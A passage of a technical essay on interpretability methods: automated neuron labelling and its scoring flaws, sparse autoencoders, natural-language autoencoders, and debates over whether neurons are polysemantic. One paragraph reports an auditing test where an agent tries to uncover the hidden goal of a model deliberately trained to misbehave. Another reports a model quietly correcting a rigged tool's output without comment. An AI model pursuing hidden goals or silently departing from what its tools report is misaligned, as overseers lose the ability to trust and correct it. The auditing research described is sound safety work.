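Generating many candidate descriptions for each neuron made a big difference. For neuron 8,883 in the last layer, a candidate about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, one about capital letters scored 0.28, and one listing word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. Giving each neuron two descriptions, one for positive activations and one for negative, was also useful. For example, one neuron has its most positive activations on text about the east coast and the Eastern Sierra, and its most negative on text about Puget Sound and the Pacific Northwest.

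Choi and colleagues compared their automated labels with those of a human expert on 100 neurons. The expert could see the scores and revise, and spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. The automated labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the automated label was better for 75 of the neurons. Because they had trained the simulator on labels similar to the automated ones, they repeated the test with an ordinary language model as the simulator. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated labels and 0.34 for the expert's. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. At the expert's pace, writing a description for every pole would have taken about 55,000 hours.

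So automated labelling was already as good as a quick human effort in 2024, at least by this measure. But a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activations, and most of the test excerpts activated the neuron strongly. Choi and colleagues say that neurons with a large influence on a particular output often have weaker activations in that case, and the descriptions may not fit those activations.

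### Do the labels hold up?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 neurons whose OpenAI labels were among the best, with scores of at least 0.8. They checked whether each neuron activated on everything its label described and on nothing else. The neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the examples on which the neurons were active. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Within this group, labels with higher scores were not more accurate.

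A bad label can score well if the test rarely includes text that would expose its mistake. Take a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about 2001, which is half of what it covers. OpenAI's test used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 1 in 2,000, so the mistake will almost never affect the score.

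Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this into a general test of scoring methods. They checked whether the score of a correct neuron description fell when they added random wrong examples until it covered twice as much, and when they instead removed half of what it covered. Only 5 of the 18 methods passed both tests reliably. For instance, human raters often judge whether a label fits a neuron's top images. If the neuron responds to pets, the label "animals" is too broad, but it fits every image and gets a perfect score.

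Correlation calculated on a random sample of inputs passed both tests. When half the sample consisted of top excerpts, as in OpenAI's test, doubling what the label covered lowered the score for only about 60% of neurons. Transluce used an even larger share of top excerpts, 20 for every 5 random ones, so some of its labels are probably too broad. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" could still get a high score.

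Better scoring is possible, but having people check explanations is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) estimates that having three human raters judge 180 inputs for one neuron and one explanation costs about $2.20 and still leaves an expected error of 20% to 25%. The $2.20 is nearly 50 times what Transluce paid to label a neuron.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the labeled neurons for the concepts their labels describe. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced some neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is", and checked whether the answer became 2001. Other tasks involved verb tenses, capital cities and unit conversion. Choosing neurons in each layer by how confidently their labels matched the concept worked no better than choosing at random on most tasks, though number labels did somewhat better than chance.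 Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words worked far better on every task, so the network had useful neurons that the label-based method missed.

GPT-4 wrote those labels for a 2019 model, and stronger explainers would probably do better. But even a completely accurate description of when a neuron activates may not help in deciding which neurons to edit.

### Sparse autoencoders

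Many researchers blame the poor labels on polysemantic neurons. A sparse autoencoder provides different units to label. It is a small second network that takes an activation vector x, computes a much longer list of numbers f, and uses that list to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the loss small. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector x̂, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. The learned features are the columns of D, each of which is a direction in activation space. If the penalty works, only a few features are active on any one token, and people hope that each will have a single meaning.

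The two terms conflict. Suppose x consists of one feature at strength s. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = s − λ/2, so the autoencoder underestimates even a feature that it has found perfectly. Newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest values. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used a version that keeps 32. For the largest model in the study, whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, the autoencoder chose those 32 from 262,144 features.

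Researchers can label these features the same way they label neurons, but there are many more features than neurons. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), labelling the public set of autoencoders for two of Google's smaller Gemma models would take tens of millions of descriptions, and doing the same for the largest Llama models could take hundreds of millions or billions. The number of features is not a property of the network, because the researchers who train an autoencoder choose how many it has.

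Whatever x̂ leaves out of x has no feature and therefore no label. Researchers usually measure how much x̂ captures as the share of the variance in x that it reproduces, though software packages don't all calculate this the same way. Researchers also replace x with x̂ in the network and measure how much worse its predictions get. Heap and colleagues describe the standard score, which compares this decline with the decline from replacing x with zeros.

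That comparison can make a large error look small. If the network's loss is normally 3, rises to 3.2 with the rebuilt activations and rises to 10 with zeros in their place, the autoencoder seems to have recovered 97% of what matters. But the remaining 0.2 can reflect a large loss of ability. When OpenAI ran GPT-4 on activations from a 16-million-feature autoencoder in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The missing part isn't necessarily noise, and a list of features doesn't show what it contains.

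Heap and colleagues raised a different doubt. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so the copies had learned nothing. A language model then wrote descriptions for 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each description, the researchers gave the language model, in a separate prompt, text with certain tokens marked and asked whether the markings fitted the description.

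In the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained model. The scoring method still worked, since scores fell almost to the level of guessing when the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh random numbers every time the token occurred. The gap between trained and random networks was also wider in smaller models.

Their explanation is that text already has structure, which a random network largely passes on. A given word starts out as the same vector every time, and even random layers turn it into something recognisable. The descriptions of these features are true, since the features do respond to particular words. But in random networks, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. So a high average score shows that the units are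 easy to describe, but not that the descriptions capture anything the network learned.

### Putting whole activations into words

The most recent family of tools does without components. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the best-known version at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a residual-stream vector h and writes a few paragraphs of text z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to work out the vector. The loss is the average of

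‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

over a large number of activations. As with a sparse autoencoder, the activation has to pass through a bottleneck, but the bottleneck is a passage of English instead of a list of features.

The loss doesn't require the text to make sense. When the researchers skipped a preparatory stage, some runs drifted into gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. To prevent this, they first trained both copies on text summaries written by another model. After this stage, the copies could reproduce 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80%, and the explanations mostly remained readable.

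The explanations have helped solve some puzzles. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to training examples with English questions and untranslated foreign-language answers. In another case, someone had rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate method based on gradients and learned features supported this.

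Editing the text explanation can also change the model's behaviour. When Claude was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the explanation to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed to fit about half the time. In another test, an AI agent had to discover the hidden goal of a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools.

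This kind of procedure is attractive for the redundancy argument because someone can ask what a model is representing at a given word and get an answer in English, without knowing which neurons are involved. But it is hard to know whether the answer is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts often contain false claims about what the model has just read. When shown a passage about Korean history, for instance, the tool named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Readers can check claims about the passage against the passage itself, but they have no comparable way to check claims about what the model is thinking.

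Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is built into the training. A text succeeds if it lets the reconstructor pick out the right activation, and a misleading text can do that too, just as a nickname can identify a person without describing them accurately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar tool whose texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear classifiers applied directly to the activations did better at classifying them.

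More training doesn't reliably fix these problems. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the tools on auditing tasks, such as noticing that a model had made something up. Performance improved on every task early in training, but long training made it worse on some. Extensions that use several layers and positions helped, as did one that reduces false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the training signal and kept the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of unsupported claims. These problems may well shrink over the next few years.

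Even a perfect version of the tool would be limited, because it reads only one vector at one position and layer. Its developers say it gives no insight into how representations combine across layers or which algorithm the model is running. It might report that an activation in the modular addition network represents 50 plus 80, but it would not produce the trigonometry the network uses to add them. The tool is also slow. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

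### What "every component" covers

Transluce spent about $21,000 to describe every neuron of an 8-billion-parameter model in two sentences each, so premise 1 is true in a literal sense. But "every" covers only the units chosen for description. Transluce left out the model's 1,024 attention heads, and the scoring methods that Oikarinen and colleagues compared don't apply to heads because they need a unit whose activation is a single number. Describing every feature of a sparse autoencoder leaves out whatever part of the model's activations the features fail to reconstruct.

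A method can also cover every component without covering everything each one does. A neuron's label is based on a few dozen excerpts out of billions of tokens, mostly those with the most extreme activations. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations with both signs negative for the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B would miss that it usually has the opposite effect. Likewise, an ablation score applies only to the prompts the researcher tried.

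The largest gap is in testing combinations of units. Twenty units form 1,048,575 possible groups that could be removed, and a sweep of single ablations tests only 20 of them. Most groups presumably have no interesting effect, but the sweep doesn't show which ones do.

Researchers can narrow most of these gaps with the same tools, by sampling weaker activations, patching in both directions, or removing a few components and rerunning the sweep. These steps are general procedures too, so the gaps don't refute the redundancy argument. But they cast some doubt on premise 2, which says that the procedures return whatever is worth knowing when someone asks. Gong and colleagues found the backup heads by asking what changes when three particular heads are missing. They could ask that because other researchers had already spent months on one circuit in GPT-2 small and worked out what those three heads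 do.

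## Whether single components have roles that can be written down

Both sides of the redundancy argument assume that components have roles that someone could write down. After 2020, many interpretability researchers stopped believing this about neurons and turned to learned features instead. Several 2026 studies argue that these researchers gave up on neurons too early, but critics think the studies use a low standard for what counts as a role.

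### The cat-and-car neuron

The doubts about neurons go back to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google introduced in 2014. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in it that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* later retold the example for a general audience. "Cats or cars" is a true description of the neuron, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether the neuron would also respond to a lion or a lorry.

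The 2020 paper also described a circuit that seemed to explain such mixtures. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that a signal for cars appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. He and Olah concluded that the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover, and this became the original example of superposition. If networks really pack concepts in this way, even an accurate catalogue of their neurons would be nearly useless. Cars could have shared neurons with boats or lamps almost as easily, so their pairing with dogs reveals little about how the network works.

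Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had a person rate the interpretability of neurons and learned features in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Learned features typically scored about 12.

Other evidence from that year was more mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for more than 100 concepts in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, the models represented many concepts through combinations of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. In middle layers, some neurons seemed to be dedicated to a single higher-level property of the text.

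### Learned features are not a fixed list either

If neurons are mixtures, it makes sense to look for the ingredients. Sparse autoencoders seemed to find them, but the features they find depend on choices researchers make, such as the autoencoder's size. A small autoencoder might find one feature for cars, while a larger one trained on the same activations finds separate features for sports cars, vans and taxis. Researchers call this feature splitting, and nothing in the network determines which set of features is the right one.

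A related problem, absorption, follows from how autoencoders are trained. Suppose an activation contains "animal" and "dog", each at strength 1 and in perpendicular directions, and every feature direction has length 1. An autoencoder that uses one feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two needs a value of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dog feature that already includes the animal part. The animal feature then stays off for dogs, so its label, "animals", is wrong about them.

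Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes these problems in practice. Different teams produced conflicting maps of the same model, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature that researchers thought meant "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

This is a serious drawback for someone who wants a catalogue. Two teams studying the same network's neurons can compare their entries one by one and correct each other, because the neurons are the same whoever studies them. Teams with different autoencoders don't have the same entries to compare, and part of what each describes is its own autoencoder.

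### Circuits built from neurons

Learned features still seemed to have one clear advantage, which was that researchers needed far fewer of them to account for a given behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with the verb-agreement task, comparing circuits made of neurons with circuits made of features from publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence templates, and for each one they chose the circuit on 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others. Their main measure was

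faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb, M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything outside it held at its average, and ∅ is the model with everything held at its average. If the whole model prefers the correct verb by 4 points, the fully averaged one by 1 point and the circuit alone by 3.7, the faithfulness is 2.7/3, or 0.9. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula after averaging out the circuit and leaving the rest alone. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

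Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' activations. In this model, a neuron's output vector has 4,096 coordinates, so treating each coordinate as a unit splits one neuron's contribution into thousands of small changes. When Arora and colleagues used the activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

They closed the remaining gap with a better attribution method. The usual method averages gradients over several points between two prompts, which took them ten backward passes. The replacement takes one backward pass through a simplified version of the network, in which the nonlinear functions are replaced with linear ones for that prompt. With both changes, circuits of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both measures and were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

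Unlike circuits of neurons, circuits of features sometimes also have to include the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a separate unit.

The neurons in a small circuit don't necessarily have roles that people can describe. Arora and colleagues have some evidence from questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons that handled particular steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. But the roles belonged to sets of neurons rather than single neurons, and the task's steps were easy to name in advance.

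### What the cat-and-car neuron detects

Cammarata published his essay in October 2026 and called it a working hypothesis. He had looked again at the pictures that activate the cat-and-car neuron, which he had seen hundreds of times, and spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common. His answer, which thezvi quotes, was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

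Other pictures support this. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes push it in the opposite direction, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Hindustan Times adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. "V shape" is a better description than "cats or cars" because it predicts these results, including the response to the corner of a pool table, which "cats or cars" would not predict.

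But that description may be incomplete. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an October 30 revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. If the neuron responds more to a cat than to an equally pointed flame, someone predicting its activation needs to know about both the shape and the animal.

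In the same network, Cammarata found more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. When he is stuck on a neuron, he asks how he would describe it without using groups of nouns. Automated labelling would often miss such cases, because a label like "cats and cars" fits most of the images that activate the V-shape neuron most strongly.

He also rejects the interpretation of the car-and-dog circuit that he helped publish. If the network had stored the car feature across the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read that combination, and he found that none does. As far as he knows, no one has published a second circuit of this kind.

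### Growing by generalisation

Cammarata attributes most of what still looks polysemantic to a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step makes sense.

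Sometimes a neuron has a single role that the researcher fails to recognise. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of random-looking characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. He thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture. But the strings were encoded text, and both the decoded text and the translated Bengali contained words with "pr".

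Superposition and recursive generalization both produce neurons that respond to several things, so a list of those things often can't distinguish the two. We can distinguish them by looking at what happens when the network runs short of neurons. Under superposition, it starts combining unrelated concepts that rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalization, its neurons cover broader categories.

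Cammarata tested this by retraining InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He kept the model size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the large ones, separate neurons covered particular kinds. He didn't find unrelated concepts combined in one neuron at any size.

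This result is the best evidence in the essay because superposition predicts a different one. It suggests that the messiness of the original network came from a design that trained badly, which engineers can fix. But the network is a small image classifier, and "easy to interpret" is a less strict standard than measuring how well people can predict what each neuron will do.

### What counts as one job

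For language models, Cammarata relies on audits. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3. A smaller share of neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning, about 70% in a random sample of 500.

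With 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70% is only about four percentage points either way. The choice of what to count as one job can matter much more, as Cammarata himself says. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to stories of other voyages and technologies of the period, such as steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 on each of 100 tokens about the *Titanic* and 3 on each of 5,000 tokens about other voyages. A researcher who looks only at activations of at least half the maximum will conclude that the neuron is about the *Titanic*, but one who looks at the top tenth of activations will find that 410 of those 510 tokens are about other voyages.

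Some of the extra roles that components appear to have are artifacts of the tools used to study them. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated roles until Cammarata noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had shown only the text before the activation, which hid the connection.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he doesn't think the work significantly changes the big picture. The worry is that a clever enough person can find something in common between almost any two things. If "related" covers "iy" and "do it yourself", it needs a limit, or the 90% figure would be high for any network.

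How many roles a neuron seems to have also depends on how you count them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to break a neuron's behaviour into small, testable conditions, then groups these by similarity of wording. It can split a single neuron into one cluster about causes and another about the use of prepositions, which it treats as separate things to explain. Cammarata might well say the same neuron has one role with an offshoot.

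He replies that the count matters less than the reason things share a neuron. He doesn't think much in interpretability depends on whether people lump together closely related idioms from two languages. This fairly answers the charge that his figure is imprecise, but it leaves open who decides whether the reason is a good one. Other people could test a description by writing it from part of the data and checking whether it predicts the rest. The V shape does well on an informal version of this test.

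### Why 1.7% and 90% measure different things

Much of the excitement about the essay came from comparing two numbers. OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, while the new audit found one main role for 90%. As thezvi points out, the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The 1.7% figure is for GPT-2 XL, while the 90% figure is for a 2025 model with about 20 times as many parameters. The two figures also count different units. Transluce labelled one neuron with the east coast for one sign of its activation and the Pacific Northwest for the other. That neuron has two jobs, but each of its signs, or poles, has only one. If every neuron were like this, 0% of neurons and 100% of poles would have a single job.

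The tests differ as well. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote an explanation and OpenAI scored how well that explanation predicted the neuron's activations. The 2026 audit asked whether the neuron has one main job. A neuron can pass the second test easily and fail the first. Imagine 10,000 tokens, of which 100 are days of the week, and a neuron that is fully active on 50 of those and off everywhere else. "Days of the week" is a reasonable description of its one job. But the correlation between the description and the activations is

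(50 × 9,900) / √(100 × 9,900 × 50 × 9,950) ≈ 0.71

which is below the 0.8 that OpenAI used as its mark of a good explanation. By that mark, the 2023 share was even lower than 1.7%, at about 0.3%.

The new GPT-2 XL sample covers the same network as the 2023 project, so the rise from 1.7% to about 70% can't be due to a better model. It comes from better tools, a different definition of success, or both. Separating the two would require scoring the new descriptions with the old test.

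### Testing the descriptions

In November 2026, a companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, put neuron descriptions to stricter tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In models like this, each layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a small unit called a router sends each token to only a few of them.

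They first asked how many neurons matter at once. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the normal loss is 2, a typical figure, the rise is 0.058, which means the model gives the correct next token about 6% less probability on average. They describe the effect on the model's abilities as modest, though a small rise in loss can hide a larger drop in particular skills.

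Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This partly addresses Transluce's concern about labels based on extreme activations, since weaker ones seem to account for a small part of what neurons do overall, at least in this model.

Next, Tigges and colleagues looked for a better way to count a neuron's jobs. They grouped its activations by which earlier neurons drove them and which later neurons used them, and called each group a mode. Whether two texts belong to the same mode depends on these connections, not on how similar the texts look. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

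This partly answers Nanda's complaint, because the network's connections, rather than a person's sense of what is related, determine what belongs together. But the researchers still have to choose how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode, and someone still has to describe each mode in words.

AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on each neuron, and the team tested them in several ways.

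- Detection: given a description, a language model judged whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: the model predicted the neuron's activation token by token in passages where the neuron was highly active. The researchers then put the predicted activations into the network in place of the real ones. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that they considered restorable.
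- Input synthesis: the model used the description to write new text. The text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages that activate it and on passages that don't. Among a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron. Random text also rarely contains near misses, such as a mention of a neighbouring state for the Colorado neuron.

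Simulation is harder to pass by luck, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each word, and those predictions are compared with the network's actual activations. It still covers only strong activations. A description passes the input synthesis test only if it identifies something the neuron really responds to, but if the neuron responds to two kinds of input, a description of just one would pass as easily as a complete one. Together, the tests show that most of these descriptions are substantially right about strong activations, which is far better than OpenAI's 2023 labels did.

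Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. They studied MLP neurons in one model, so their results provide no direct evidence about attention heads.

How agents produced these descriptions matters as much to the redundancy argument as how good the descriptions are. If neurons have roles that a short text can capture, a catalogue of them is possible. But the agents found those roles by running the same kind of investigation on one neuron after another, and someone could equally well run that general procedure on request.

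### What activates a neuron and what it adds

Most of this work studies which inputs activate a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead study what the neuron contributes to the model's output. They also address the main objections to studying neurons: that neurons activate on unrelated inputs, that models represent concepts differently in different layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

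On the first objection, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their leading example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. It therefore looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though its output has a single, obvious meaning.

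Transluce's automated description of this neuron doesn't mention John, because it covers only when the neuron activates. Reading the neuron's output vector in the usual direction wouldn't help either, because the neuron has an effect only when its activation is negative and so adds the reverse of that vector. A catalogue that recorded only activating texts or only weights would have missed the neuron's role.

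A neuron's output vector is fixed, so if it combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both every time it was active. The 1% figure suggests that this seldom happens, which is a narrower claim than "neurons have one meaning". Someone who knows that this neuron adds "John" can predict the effect of ablating it during a discussion of the Gospels. They can't predict when it will be active, since the list of contexts in which the word "John" might be needed could be very long. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same two researchers, Shone and Dunlap, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning a fixed push that the context turns on or off. On that view, each catalogue entry must include both the push and the conditions for it.

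Researchers tested the second objection by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If layers used different codes, an output vector that meant "John" in layer 28 would mean something else in layer 15. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a catalogue can use one vocabulary for entries from different layers.

Their third finding partly supports the objection. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so facts are distributed, as the objection holds. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person can still read them. No single entry in the catalogue would contain the fact, so finding it would require knowing which entries work together.

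### A smaller share but a larger number

Goodfire measured sparsity, the small share of neurons that matter at once, in one model. A group publishing as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and reported the results on November 28 (inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). For each model, it measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

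The results support Goodfire in one respect. In all four families of ordinary models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many (36 × 21.5/37.9). The number needed rose in the other families too.

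| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The result for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left out a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included its neurons, Tigges and colleagues' rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%.

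In mixture-of-experts models, neurons can look more selective than they are because each expert only sees the tokens that the router sends it. The neurons in these models look unusually selective, in that each one's strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. To check how much of this came from the routing, inneratom-ai took two such models and sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

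Neurons may still have describable roles, and the falling share fits Cammarata's view that larger models have narrower neurons. A labelling study that inneratom-ai plans to publish next should test his 90% figure more directly. The current study does cast doubt on the hope that clean neurons make for short explanations. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need more than 20 working years to read the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token.

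That number is very different from the 200 neurons that were enough for verb agreement, but the two experiments had very different requirements. Arora and colleagues wanted to preserve one choice, and they held the other neurons at their average, which kept whatever the test sentences had in common. The 23-model study set the other neurons to zero, and the remaining ones had to support nearly everything the model predicts, from grammar and spelling to the topic and the next fact. A few hundred neurons are often enough to answer a specific question, provided a procedure can find the right ones.

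## What close study of single components has found

General procedures could find the right neurons and still miss something important about them. Premise 2 of the redundancy argument is that they miss nothing important. One way to test this premise is to take components that researchers have studied closely and compare what the general procedures had already found with what the closer study added.

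### Curve detectors

One early layer of InceptionV1, the image network that contains the cat-and-car neuron, has 480 neurons, ten of which respond to curves. Two general methods are enough to show this. One collects the images that activate a neuron most strongly. The other, feature visualization, starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make the neuron's activation as high as possible. For these ten neurons, both methods yield images full of arcs.

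Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined the ten neurons more closely in *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021), two articles in the online journal Distill. They generated images of curves at many angles. Each neuron responded most strongly to one orientation, and as the curve rotated away from it, that neuron's activation faded while the activation of the neuron with the next orientation grew. Together they cover all orientations. They respond to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels, about a quarter of the width of the image.

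The team then read the more than 50,000 weights involved in curve detection and found that they follow a simple pattern. Each curve detector takes input from a patch of the previous layer, which has its own detectors for lines and simpler curves. At each place in the patch, the curve detector's weights are positive for lines that run along the arc and negative for lines at conflicting angles. A detector for rainbow-shaped arcs, for example, has positive weights for a rising line on the left, a flat one at the top and a falling one on the right. Rotating this pattern gives the approximate weights of the other nine detectors, so understanding one is enough to understand all ten.

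"Curve Circuits" tested its explanation of how a network detects curves by setting the weights of a set of curve detectors by hand, following the explanation without copying the trained values. The resulting neurons responded to curves in much the same way as the trained ones. General analysis methods don't provide enough detail to rebuild neurons like this. A current labelling tool might well describe one of them as "arcs that open downwards", but nobody could build the neuron from that label. The hand-built neurons show that the method described in the paper is enough to detect curves, but the evidence that the trained network uses the same method comes from its weights.

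### The head that lowers the right answer

In the 2022 analysis of the sentence about Mary and John, attribution identified a few attention heads that lower the score for the correct name, "Mary". One of them is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Attribution showed that this head has a large negative effect, but not why training would produce a head that makes the model worse.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) gives the reason. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", because repeating a recent word is often a good prediction. The head attends to earlier words in the text that the model is about to predict and lowers their scores, so "war" can become the top prediction. In the Mary and John sentence, the same operation lowers the score of "Mary", which is unhelpful there, but in ordinary text it keeps the model from being too confident about repetition.

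One check used only the weights. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token lowers the score of that same token so strongly that it is among the ten most affected, out of roughly 50,000. Another check reversed the usual ablation. The researchers kept only the part of the head's behaviour that their description covers, replaced the rest with averages, and calculated

share explained = 1 − D(only the described part kept) / D(whole head ablated)

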